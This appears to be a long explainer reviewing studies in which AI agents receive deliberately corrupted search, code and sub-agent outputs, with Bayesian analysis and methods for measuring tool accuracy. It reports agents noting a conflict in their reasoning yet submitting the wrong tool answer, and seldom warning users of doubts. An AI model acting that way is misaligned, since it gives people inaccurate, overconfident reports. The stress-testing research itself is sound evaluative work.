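The models used a Python code executor to evaluate 300 arithmetic expressions. Hidden software multiplied every number in the output by a fixed factor. In the plausible version, the result was off by a factor of between 1.01 and 2, in either direction, and the sign was also reversed in half the problems. A harsher version used factors from about 2 to 101.

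The *adoption rate* is how often the planted error appears in the agent's final answer, among runs where the error reached the agent. The *override rate* is the adoption rate on questions the model answers correctly without the tool, here in at least two of three attempts. The averages across the 14 models were:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate, plausible error | Override rate, plausible error | Adoption rate, other errors |
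|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% | 24.5% (larger factor) |

GPT-5.4 nano adopted plausible errors most often, 83% of the time for search and 60% for code. The lowest rates were 41% for search (Gemini 3.7 Flash) and 5% for code (Muse Glimmer). Without searching, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered search results.

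Stronger models did only slightly better on search. On a subset of 90 questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted between 49% and 59% of plausible errors and had override rates between 33% and 40%. These figures are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 14% to 55% for Sonnet 5's override rate. They also count a model as knowing an answer if it was right in a single attempt without the tool, which could have been a lucky guess.

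Errors did more damage when a task needed two tools. Yang and colleagues gave six models problems that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it. Accuracy was above 98% when the tools returned correct results and fell to between 20% and 26% when both returned plausible errors.

### When adopting a wrong return is reasonable

In a test on long documents, seven models answered multiple-choice questions without seeing the text, using a report from a sub-agent that had it. When the report contained a planted wrong answer, the models adopted it 95% of the time. They got 40% of the questions right on their own and 99% with an accurate report, so an agent in that position should believe the report.

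Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Suppose the model would answer A by itself and the tool returns B. Let m be the probability that the model's own answer is right, and t the probability that the tool's is. B is right if the tool is right and the model is wrong, and A is right if it is the other way round. If their errors are independent, and either source is about equally likely to land on any particular wrong answer, then

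odds of B against A = t(1 − m) / [m(1 − t)] = [t / (1 − t)] / [m / (1 − m)]

The agent should use the answer from the source with the higher odds of being right. If a tool is right 95% of the time, a model with 60% confidence in its own answer should switch to the tool's answer, because the odds are almost 13 to 1 in the tool's favor. A model with 99% confidence should keep its own answer, which is favored by about 5 to 1.

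Some of the agents' behavior fits this pattern. In the search test, adoption was 60% for facts that never change and 77% for facts that change quickly, where a model's memory is more likely to be out of date. With code, the models adopted 56% of the wrong results that had the right sign but only 15% of those with the wrong sign. They also accepted 13% of errors in addition, compared with 57% in logarithms, which are harder to check by estimating.

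One can also compare the crude policies of always accepting a tool's output and always ignoring it. Yang and colleagues ran six of the models with correct search results, and their accuracy was 94%, against an average of 53% without the tool. If a fraction f of outputs is wrong, and accepting a wrong one always gives a wrong answer, an agent that always accepts scores 0.94 × (1 − f), which is better than 0.53 as long as f is below about 44%. For the code executor, the same six models scored 99.8% with the tool and 86% without it, so the break-even point is about 14%. Search is worth accepting at a much higher error rate because it improves the models' accuracy more than the code executor does.

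Every tool output in the experiment was wrong, but the prompt gave no indication of this. A Bayesian agent would have started from the tool's ordinary reliability and would also have accepted many of the plausible errors, even in arithmetic, because a working Python interpreter is more reliable than a model calculating unaided. Better evidence of excessive trust comes from outputs the agent had good reason to reject, such as a number with the wrong sign or "11" as the name of a chancellor.

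Natural errors seem to do less harm per error than planted ones. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about images using tools such as object detectors and text readers. They made the agent commit to an answer immediately before and after each tool call. In a sample of calls that another model could check against the image, the tool was wrong in 309 where the agent's earlier answer was right. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of these (13.9%). This figure is rough because two rounds of automatic checking disagreed on 35% of the calls. It is probably lower than the override rates above because a natural error may be unrelated to the question, whereas Yang and colleagues planted errors that targeted the answer.

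Liu and colleagues also wrote false detector reports about objects that were plainly in the picture. The model gave a probability of 0.993 that the object was visible after a report that the detector had found it, and 0.142 after a report that it had found nothing. The odds after the two reports differ by a factor of about 860, which is roughly what one would expect from a detector with a sensitivity and specificity of 97%, whatever the model's prior. When the model was instructed to distrust reports that contradict the image, the probability after a report of nothing rose to 0.461, which corresponds to a detector that is right about 92% of the time. A good detector could plausibly have either accuracy, but the model had no information about how good this one was.

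Sometimes an agent doesn't check whether a tool's output is reliable, even when it can. Wang and Vemuri (2026), in *When the Tool Decides*, gave small Qwen2.5 models a neural network that sorts scientific papers into subjects and makes natural errors. The 7-billion-parameter model's answers matched the network's 98% to 99% of the time. The model's own judgment was less accurate than the network in every group of papers, so it did better by following the network. The model could also request an anomaly score meant to flag doubtful cases, but in 83% of queries it made only one call, accepted the label and didn't request the score.

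### Noticing a problem and repeating it anyway

An agent can find the right answer and still report the tool's wrong one. Yang and colleagues examined the reasoning just before the final answer in runs where a model adopted a plausible error. They had the full reasoning for two Qwen3 models. In the code runs, the smaller model mentioned a conflict or other problem 88% of the time and wrote down the correct value 73% of the time, compared with 96% and 64% for the larger model. The GPT and Gemini models expose only summaries of their reasoning, so the lower rates for most of them are hard to interpret.

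These percentages cover only the runs that ended badly. The larger Qwen3 model adopted 19% of the plausible code errors, and its doubts may well have kept it from adopting the error in many of the other runs. The label was also broad and included remarks about rounding and formatting. Still, working out the correct product and then submitting a different one is hard to defend.

Agents rarely told users about these doubts. Among final answers that repeated a planted search or code error, 4.2% contained a warning. One model, Muse Glimmer, accounted for most of the warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%. Failing to warn the user is harder to excuse than repeating the error. An agent that puts a 60% probability on the tool's answer may reasonably give that answer, particularly if it has nothing better, but it should say it is unsure.

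When the same wrong results came in the user's message instead of from the code executor, average adoption across six models fell from 40% to 2%. There was no such drop for search results or sub-agent summaries. It makes sense to trust Python somewhat more than a number of unknown origin. But the prompt for the code tool also told the models to use it to solve the problem, which they may have taken as an instruction to report its output.

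The models' internal states appear to reflect whether a tool result is correct. Yang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models (the numbers computed inside the network) just after the first code result. Among results the models went on to accept, the classifiers separated correct ones from corrupted ones almost perfectly. The classifiers might be detecting something superficial, such as an unusual number of decimal places, so this doesn't prove that the activations encode correctness itself. Attempts to use the difference had limited success. Pushing one model's activations in the "corrupted" direction cut its adoption of wrong results from 58 to 45 problems out of 100, but correct answers rose only from 23 to 29.

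### Using the agent's suspicion as a test

If an agent sometimes notices faulty returns, one could also treat its suspicion as a diagnostic test. The claim being tested is that the return is faulty, and the result is positive when the agent reacts to the return as a problem.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents treat a tool's return as a problem. Six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families ran 1,920 trials of multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system and a travel booking service. Each trial was set up to have one fault, except for the fault-free trials used for comparison. Three kinds of fault produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. The fourth was a silent wrong value, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. A separate model then read the agent's next words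 and judged whether the agent had treated the return as a problem.

Agents did so for 91.3% of the announced errors, 58.8% of the silent wrong values and 26.8% of the returns with no fault.

The last two rates are reasonably comparable. The same judge answered the same yes-or-no question for both and was not told which trials had faults. It agreed with a human on 86% of a sample. The fault-free figure comes from 306 calls and excludes those where the simulated service produced an error of its own, which an agent should report. However, the silent faults usually occurred at the second step, while the fault-free calls came from the middle of a run. An agent might also describe an accurate return as a problem because it is bad news for the task.

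With those reservations, the agent's suspicion has a sensitivity of 0.588 and a specificity of 0.732 for silent faults, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.588/0.268, or about 2.2. If 5% of returns were silently wrong, 50 out of 1,000 would be faulty. The agent would suspect about 29 of those, along with about 255 of the 950 sound ones. A return the agent suspects would therefore have about a 10% chance of being faulty, and one it doesn't suspect would have about a 3% chance.

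The rates are uncertain. Taking opposite ends of their 95% intervals gives likelihood ratios from about 1.3 to 4, which put the chance of a fault after an alarm between 6% and 17%. Most alarms would be false even at the top of that range.

In the patch example, suppose the test suite works as before in 95% of runs, but in the other 5% it tests an old copy of the program and reports a pass regardless of the patch. Suppose also that the agent's suspicion depends only on whether the run was faulty. A pass that the agent doesn't find suspicious would then raise the probability that the patch is correct from 0.30 to 0.63, and a suspicious pass would raise it to 0.58. The agent would therefore be wrong to discard a suspicious pass, and a lack of suspicion should reassure it only a little.

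Reasoning did not consistently help agents handle faulty tool returns. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with the ordinary version from the same family. After a fault, the reasoning models were 9 percentage points less likely to treat the return as a problem, but 10 points more likely to change their next action. Yang and colleagues, however, found that switching on reasoning made two Qwen3 models adopt plausible errors less often with all three tools. The results may differ because Kraishan judged whether agents saw a problem only from what they wrote, and a reasoning model may act on a doubt without mentioning it. *When Tools Fail*, a benchmark of tasks with faulty tools, found that fault tolerance improved with model size, but 3.66 times more slowly than ordinary task performance.

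### Instructions and reliability labels

The easiest remedy is to tell the agent how to handle doubtful returns. Yang and colleagues tried three additions to the prompt, which told the model to weigh the return against what it already knew ("compare"), to run a substantively different check if the two conflicted ("verify"), and to report conflicts to the user ("disclose"). The table shows average accuracy on correct returns and average adoption of plausible errors across six models.

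| Tool and measure | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search: accuracy | 94.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Search: adoption | 75.4% | 67.6% | 70.0% | 72.0% |
| Sub-agent: accuracy | 68.1% | 63.7% | 69.9% | 66.4% |
| Sub-agent: adoption | 39.0% | 29.3% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
| Code: accuracy | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Code: adoption | 40.2% | 31.2% | 30.4% | 38.6% |

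"Compare" reduced adoption of errors most for search and sub-agents, but it also made the models reject good information. Qwen3-30B's accuracy when given correct search results fell from 91% to 72%. "Verify" caused almost no such rejection, so it is the better default, but its effect was uneven. It cut GPT-5.4 nano's adoption of code errors from 60% to 31% but did not change its adoption of search errors.

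Kraishan tested a vaguer instruction, which was less effective. It asked two Claude models to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. The models noticed 60.6% of silent faults without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

Requiring an agent to check its work seems to be more effective than making the check optional. Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026), in *When Tools Lie*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 31 mathematics problems and corrupted one tool result per problem. With no checking step, accuracy fell from 100% to 72% for Haiku and to 81% for Sonnet. When the software stopped every agent before it submitted an answer and told it to check its work, both models got every problem right. When the agents could choose whether to call a checking tool, accuracy stayed between 79% and 85%, largely because they seldom called it.

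With the compulsory check, each model also wrongly flagged a correct tool result in 1 of 31 fault-free problems (3.2%), compared with none when checking was optional. With so few problems, the true rate could easily be above 10%. The 3.2% also isn't comparable to Kraishan's 26.8%, because flagging a result as wrong is a much stricter criterion than reacting to it as a problem. The perfect score should be treated with caution too, because the problems were easy enough to solve without tools.

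Reliability labels are closer to what a Bayesian agent needs. Yang and colleagues attached a numerical reliability label to each corrupted search result and told the models to consider it. Average adoption was 71.5% with a label of 0.10 and 73.7% with a label of 0.95, a difference that was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The words "low" and "high" produced a slightly larger gap, with adoption at 70.3% and 74.9%. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels had no clear effect.

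If the label meant the probability that a result is right, the difference should have been much larger. For a model with 53% confidence in its own answer, the formula above gives the tool's answer a 94% chance of being the better of the two at a reliability of 0.95, and a 9% chance at 0.10. Real adoption wouldn't fall to 9%, because a model with no good answer of its own might as well use a doubtful result, and because several pages that agree can be more convincing than any one of them. But neither reason can explain a gap of only two percentage points.

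The models may not have understood the number, since the prompt didn't explain what 0.10 measured. They also weren't asked to calculate a probability, as in ProteinWorld. Adding "reliability: 0.10" to a tool's output probably isn't enough to make an agent take its reliability into account.

Yang and colleagues also trained three models to resist corrupted search results. The method that worked most consistently, which rewards a good response over a bad one to the same search results, lowered adoption of the corrupted results by 1 to 5 percentage points.

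### Why recovery rates differ

Some experiments suggest that agents almost never recover from bad tool returns, and others that they nearly always do. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* is among the most encouraging. The experimenters started with runs in which an agent had correctly answered a question from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia pages. They replaced one important tool return with a faulty one and let the agent continue with tools that worked correctly. Across 3,175 such runs, 87.5% of those judged still ended in the right answer, and 54.8% did so without the agent acknowledging the error. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the condition, and Llama 3.3 70B in 71% to 78%.

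*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) kept the questions and the agent's prompt and tools fixed and varied only what came back: accurate pages, misleading pages or no evidence. The F1 score measures how much the words of the agent's answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 with accurate pages, 22.3 with no evidence, 9.5 with related but wrong pages and 4.7 when every search returned the wrong page. It scored 39.1 when only the first search was misleading and the later ones were accurate.

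| Experiment | Faulty returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, three models (*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*) | One | 87.5% correct |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | The first | F1 of 39.1, against 44.8 with no fault |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B (Zhang and colleagues) | All | F1 of 4.7 or 9.5 |
| Mathematics, no checking step (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi) | One | 72% and 81% correct |
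| Tasks with several steps (Kraishan) | One silent fault | Same end state as a clean run in 60%, against 63% with no fault |
| Factual questions, 14 models (Yang and colleagues) | All | 68% adopted the error |

Most of the variation depends on whether the agent could get a correct return later. In the mathematics study, only one call was corrupted, so an agent that repeated it received the true value. Of the 55 agents that had to check their work, 11 repeated the call. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, repeating a search didn't help, because the software rewrote every set of results to remove the correct answer. Their code executor applied the same factor each time, so running the program again seemed to confirm the error. An agent could have exposed the error by printing 2 + 2, but it would first have needed to suspect the tool.

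Measured recovery also depends on which questions are used and how recovery is defined. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* used only questions that the agent had already answered correctly, which excludes those where it was most likely to struggle. Kraishan measured recovery by whether files, bookings and other records ended up as they did in a clean run of the same model. Two clean runs matched only 63% of the time, so a silent fault made no clear difference on this measure. The measure also counts an agent as recovered if it tells the user a wrong balance but changes no records.

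For a developer, the most useful comparison is with no evidence, because it shows when a tool is worse than none. GPT-4o scored 52.7 on HotpotQA with no evidence and 2.8 when every page was wrong. It used 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps on average, so it may have kept searching until it ran out of steps rather than believing the wrong pages. A Bayesian agent would have trusted the search tool less with each irrelevant page and eventually answered from memory.

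Rejecting a wrong tool output only helps if the agent's memory is good. Zhang and colleagues added a filter that accepted an output only if repeated queries gave consistent results. With Qwen2.5-7B, the filter rejected nearly all the corrupted pages, but the agent's answers improved only modestly because it then had to rely on what it already knew. With Llama 3.1 8B, the filter made the answers worse.

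### Confidence after search and after code

A tool can also affect how sure the agent is of its answer. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, ran a pilot study with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct in three versions: without tools, with instructions to use a tool, and after training to use one. The tool was web search for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They looked at questions that all three versions got wrong and averaged the confidence each version stated in its wrong answers. (NQ is a set of factual questions, and AIME and MATH-500 are sets of mathematics problems.)

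| Questions | Tool | Accuracy: no tool, instructed, trained | Confidence when wrong: no tool, instructed, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Search | 15.5%, 34.3%, 43.1% | 0.88, 0.90, 0.95 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 18.7%, 22.4%, 27.4% | 0.86, 0.91, 0.97 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 12.2%, 4.4%, 18.2% | 0.97, 0.92, 0.87 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 15.7%, 5.8%, 19.8% | 0.97, 0.90, 0.88 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 63.4%, 48.6%, 77.0% | 0.97, 0.91, 0.89 |

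Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while code made it less confident. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the tools, because search returns noisy and ambiguous information while a program gives definite feedback. That is plausible, since a crash is a clearer warning than a page that is slightly off topic. But the study tested search on trivia and code on mathematics, so it can't rule out that the difference came from the questions.

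Some rise in confidence after a search is also justified. An agent that is right more often should be more confident overall, and because it can't tell which of its answers are wrong, its confidence in those will rise too. But the model's confidence was too high. After training with search, it answered 27% of HotpotQA questions correctly and stated an average confidence of 97% in the answers it got wrong. With code, that average was still between 87% and 89%.

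The pilot used a single model with 3 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind most current agents, so the numbers may not apply to larger models. Xuan and colleagues then trained models to state their confidence more accurately, with some success.

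## Measuring a tool's sensitivity and specificity

A developer who needs a tool's error rates usually has to measure them. Medical researchers measure a test's error rates with a diagnostic accuracy study. They give the test to patients whose true condition they can establish another way and count the errors. A developer can do the same with a log of past tool returns.

### Setting up the study

The claim has to be checkable later. "This patch is correct" is too vague, because two reviewers could disagree about it indefinitely. "A maintainer will accept this patch on review, and nobody will revert it within 30 days" can be judged true or false once the 30 days are over.

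Next, the developer lists the possible returns and decides which count as positive. For a test suite, the list might be a pass, a failure and a run that never finished. The developer should decide this before anyone looks at the results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) warns that a cutoff chosen afterwards can make a test look better than it is, especially in a small study.

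The reference standard should be independent of the tool. Pavlou and colleagues describe a study of scans for faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from around the brain. The study used the surgeons' decision to operate as its reference standard, but the surgeons had already seen the scans, so the scans influenced the decisions they were being checked against. The same problem arises when maintainers can see a patch's test results while they review it. Hiding the results until the review is over avoids this problem.

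The cases should be consecutive, such as every patch the agent wrote in March. In one study that Pavlou and colleagues cite, emergency doctors used ultrasound to look for leg clots in consecutive patients, with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that did not take patients consecutively reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities of 92% to 100%, perhaps because they left out the difficult cases.

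Few real studies meet all these conditions. *QUADAS-3* (Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2026), a tool for appraising medical accuracy studies, asks reviewers to describe the ideal trial before they assess the real ones. A developer could do the same and list each way the study they can run falls short of the ideal.

Suppose maintainers review 200 consecutive patches and find that 60 are correct. The developer then fills in a two-by-two table:

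| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 54 | 28 | 82 |
| Fail | 6 | 112 | 118 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The sensitivity is 54/60, or 0.90, and the specificity is 112/140, or 0.80. These match the figures in the running example, but here they are estimated from a sample, and another 200 patches would give slightly different estimates.

### How many false claims a study needs

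A 95% confidence interval shows how far off the specificity might be. The adjusted Wald method, a version of which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models that grade answers, is easy to work out by hand:

1. Add two successes and two failures to the counts. The suite failed 112 of 140 incorrect patches, which becomes 114 of 144, or 0.79.
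2. Calculate the standard error: √(0.79 × 0.21 / 144) = 0.034.
3. Multiply it by 1.96, which gives 0.066.
4. Subtract this from 0.79 and add it to 0.79. The interval runs from 0.73 to 0.86.

The specificity calculation uses only incorrect patches, so a study with thousands of correct patches and 20 incorrect ones provides very little information about specificity. The table shows how the interval narrows as the number of incorrect patches grows, and how this affects the probability that a passing patch is correct, with the prior fixed at 0.30 and the sensitivity at 0.90.

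| Incorrect patches | Specificity, 95% interval | Posterior after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.58 to 0.92 | 0.48 to 0.83 |
| 140 | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.58 to 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 to 0.82 | 0.63 to 0.69 |

The sensitivity is uncertain too, at 0.79 to 0.96 from 60 correct patches, but this matters less for interpreting a pass. The likelihood ratio of a pass changes by a factor of 1.2 across that interval, compared with 1.9 across the interval for specificity.

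Showing that a tool is very accurate takes a larger study. For a pass to raise the probability that a patch is correct from 0.30 to 0.95, the suite may pass only about 2% of incorrect patches. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 2%, a developer would need to run the suite on about 150 incorrect patches and have none pass. A suite with a 2% rate would reject all 150 only about 5% of the time. With a prior of 0.03, the limit is 0.15%, and the study would need about 2,000 incorrect patches.

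Incorrect patches also become scarce as agents improve. If the agent gets 90% of its patches right, the developer has to review 1,400 of them to find 140 bad ones. Breaking some patches on purpose is quicker, but artificial bugs may be easier to catch than the agent's own.

### The tool and the model that reads it

The accuracy of a mammogram depends on the radiologist who reads it. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Their sensitivities ranged from 63% to 97% and their specificities from 34% to 85%.

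Language models also differ in how well they read the same tool output. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models questions about identical data from real services, such as hotel listings and company filings. Even GPT-4o reached only 77% accuracy. As the data grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's by 91%. Most models did better overall when they wrote a program to extract the answer than when they read the data directly. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but a developer can't assume they make none.

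Even occasional misreading makes a tool's output less informative. If the agent misreads 5% of passes as failures and 5% of failures as passes, the test suite's effective sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.86 and its specificity from 0.80 to 0.77. The likelihood ratio of a pass drops from 4.5 to 3.7.

The study should record how the agent interpreted the tool's output, not how a careful human would have interpreted it. The resulting error rates apply only to that combination of tool, model and prompt. When one of them changes, the developer can often test the new combination on the same labelled cases, which avoids repeating the labelling, the part that takes the most work.

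### Returns that are neither yes nor no

The mammogram study also shows how much a yes-or-no rule can throw away. The radiologists placed each image in one of several standard categories, and the paper gives the share of readings in each category for women with and without cancer. Dividing the first share by the second gives a likelihood ratio for each level:

| Reading | Women with cancer | Women without cancer | Likelihood ratio |
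|---|---|---|---|
| Negative or benign | 15.8% | 63.6% | 0.25 |
| Probably benign | 10.0% | 20.2% | 0.50 |
| Needs more imaging | 18.0% | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| Suspicious | 38.8% | 6.3% | 6.2 |
| Highly suggestive of cancer | 17.3% | 0.4% | 46 |

The study counted every reading except the first as positive, which gives a single ratio of 2.3. But a reading of "probably benign" is evidence against cancer, even though it falls on the positive side of the line, and the most serious reading is about 20 times as strong as the average positive. (The 46 is itself rough, because only 18 readings of women without cancer fell in that category.)

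The failures in the patch example can be split the same way. The shares below are invented, but they add up to the error rates used so far.

| Return | Correct patches | Incorrect patches | Likelihood ratio | Posterior, prior 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 0.66 |
| One or two tests fail | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| Many tests fail | 1% | 55% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| The run never finishes | 4% | 10% | 0.4 | 0.15 |

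With a single category for failure, every patch that didn't pass had a 5% posterior probability of being correct. With that category split, a patch that fails one or two tests has a 13% chance, which may be enough to justify a second look. More categories require more data, though, and only 3 of the 60 correct patches in the study above would fall in the second row.

The last row is a "no useful result" category, and it needs its own likelihood ratio. Here an unfinished run counts against the patch, because a faulty patch is more likely to send the program into an endless loop. If runs stop only because the server is overloaded, unfinished runs will be equally common for correct and faulty patches, and the ratio will be 1. Similarly, a search that finds nothing relevant is weak evidence that an obscure local event didn't happen, but fairly strong evidence against a supposed ruling by a country's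 highest court.

Researchers often leave out unclear results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* reviewed 114 accuracy studies from one radiology journal and found that fewer than 20% explained how they had handled them. Omitting unclear results usually makes a test look more accurate. Pavlou and colleagues cite an analysis of heart scans in which the area under the curve, a summary of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.93 when every unclear scan counted as an error and 0.96 to 0.99 under the alternatives. Counting unclear results as errors is a sensible precaution when comparing tools, but the likelihood ratio for unclear results is better for updating a probability because it reflects what such results have meant in the past.

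Sometimes the return is ambiguous even though the underlying result was not. A log might be cut off before its last line, so the agent can't be sure whether the tests passed. Statisticians call this *soft evidence* (or virtual evidence). Let λ be how many times more probable this particular text is after a pass than after a failure. If the text depends only on whether the tests passed, its likelihood ratio for the patch is

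(λ × 0.90 + 0.10) / (λ × 0.20 + 0.80)

The ratio approaches 4.5, the value for a definite pass, when λ is very large. It is 0.125, the value for a definite failure, when λ is 0. When λ is 1, the text is uninformative. If λ is 4, the ratio is 2.3, which raises the probability that the patch is correct from 0.30 to 0.50, whereas a definite pass would raise it to 0.66.

Finding λ is difficult. A model's stated probability that the tests passed doesn't give λ directly, because it already includes the model's estimate of how often tests pass. An answer of 80%, for example, doesn't mean that λ is 4. Papamarkou and colleagues note that these stated probabilities can be systematically overconfident, and they recommend treating them as noisy observations and calibrating them against outcomes. A developer could do this by grouping the model's answers into a few bands and measuring a likelihood ratio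 for each, as with the mammogram categories.

### How accuracy studies go wrong

A study can follow all these steps and still give error rates that don't apply to the agent's next patch.

The most common reason is probably a *spectrum effect*, meaning that a test performs differently on different groups of cases. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) report in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that a test developed where a disease is common typically has a lower sensitivity where the disease is rarer. Pavlou and colleagues cite a review of 184 accuracy studies in which those comparing obviously sick patients with obviously healthy ones overestimated diagnostic performance threefold.

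For a coding agent, the equivalent mistake is to measure a test suite on patches with deliberately deleted lines. The agent's real errors are subtler, so more of them will pass. The spectrum of errors also shifts when the agent improves. Suppose half of its 700 incorrect patches contain gross errors and half contain subtle ones. The suite catches 95% of the gross errors and 65% of the subtle ones, for an overall specificity of 0.80. A new model then gets all the grossly wrong patches right, so 650 of 1,000 patches are correct and the other 350 have subtle errors. A developer who still assumes a specificity of 0.80 will expect 89% of passing patches to be correct. The true figure is 83%, because the remaining errors are the ones the suite is bad at catching.

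*Verification bias* arises when the developer checks mainly the positives. This can easily happen by accident, since maintainers have little reason to review patches that fail. Suppose that out of 1,000 patches, they review all 410 that pass and find 270 correct, but review only 59 of the 590 that fail and find 3 correct. Among the reviewed patches, the suite's sensitivity appears to be 270/273, or 0.99, and its specificity 56/196, or 0.29. The sensitivity is much too high and the specificity much too low, as is usual with this bias.

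If the 59 reviewed failures were a random sample of all failures, the developer can correct the error rates with the Begg and Greenes method from medicine. Each reviewed failure stands for ten, so the developer multiplies the 3 and the 56 by ten. But the result then depends heavily on those 3 patches. The estimated sensitivity would have been 1 if there had been none, and 0.82 if there had been 6. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, a simulation study, found that standard corrections fail when there are few false negatives, as there are here. The only real remedy is a larger random sample of failures. Reviewing passes alone still gives a useful measure of the share of passing patches that are correct, but that figure becomes out of date as soon as the prior changes.

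Scoring a tool against an *imperfect reference standard* counts errors in the labels as errors by the tool. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect diagnostic model and scored it against labels from an imperfect language model. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels had a specificity of 90%, the perfect model appeared to have a sensitivity of 53%. Out of 1,000 patients, the labels marked 190 as sick, of whom 100 were sick and 90 were healthy. The model correctly classified those 90 as healthy, but they were counted as missed cases, so it appeared to detect only 100 of 190.

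Errors in the labels can also make a tool look better than it is. Suppose the reference standard for patches is a hidden set of tests that accepts 10% of incorrect patches. If its mistakes are independent of the suite's, the measured likelihood ratio of a pass will be about 3.8 instead of 4.5. If the suite also passes every patch that the hidden tests wrongly accept, the measured ratio will be about 8.3. The second case is quite likely if the same model wrote both sets of tests, because both sets may miss the same situations.

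Finally, tools drift, so their error rates need regular checks. Rerunning the tool on stored cases after every update will reveal a change in the tool, but not a change in the patches it receives. To detect that, the developer needs to keep labelling new cases. With 50 incorrect patches a month, a fall in specificity from 0.80 to 0.60 would usually be obvious within the month, since the suite would catch about 30 instead of 40. A fall to 0.70 could easily be mistaken for chance variation. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest that an agent's controller should update more cautiously, or hand the decision to a person, when monitoring shows that a tool has drifted.

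### Estimating error rates without the truth

Labels take a lot of work to produce, and for some claims nobody can supply them. Epidemiologists face the same problem when no test for an infection is good enough to serve as the reference. Hui and Walter showed that two imperfect tests can be enough to estimate the sensitivity and specificity of both, provided that researchers apply both tests to two populations with different prevalence of the infection.

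The method works by counting. In each population, cases fall into four groups: both tests positive, both negative, and the two ways of disagreeing. The four shares add up to 1, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and two populations supply six. There are also six unknowns, namely two sensitivities, two specificities and two base rates. Each share gives an equation. For a base rate b, as *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out, the share with both tests positive is

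sens₁ × sens₂ × b + (1 − spec₁) × (1 − spec₂) × (1 − b)

A developer could run a test suite and a code-reviewing model on patches from an easy project and a hard one, then solve for both tools' error rates without reviewing any patches by hand. With three tools, patches from one project would be enough.

The method depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that each tool has the same error rates in both projects. Spectrum effects make this doubtful, because whatever makes a project harder for the agent may also make its bugs harder to detect. The second is that the two tools are conditionally independent, meaning that if we already know whether a patch is correct, one tool's result doesn't help predict the other's. If the tools make the same mistakes, the method counts their agreement as accuracy. In the extreme case, a developer might unknowingly enter the same suite twice. The two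 sets of results would always agree, and the equations would have a solution in which both tools are perfect and 41% of patches are correct, when in fact 30% are correct and a third of the passes are wrong.

Dawid and Skene's 1979 method extends the idea to many raters. A program starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote, and estimates each rater's error rates as if those answers were true. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who appear more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

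The method makes the same independence assumption, and language models violate it. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had also labelled. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. Reweighting the votes cannot correct these mistakes, because no model gave the right answer. The established methods that Kohli tried, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved. Newer methods, such as the one in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026), model the dependence explicitly but still have to assume something about its form. Even a few dozen real labels are a valuable check on any of these estimates.

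### An LLM judge as the test

An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's work. Developers use judges inside agents to check a draft before it goes out, and to score agents afterwards. In both uses, the verdict is a test result, and the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity.

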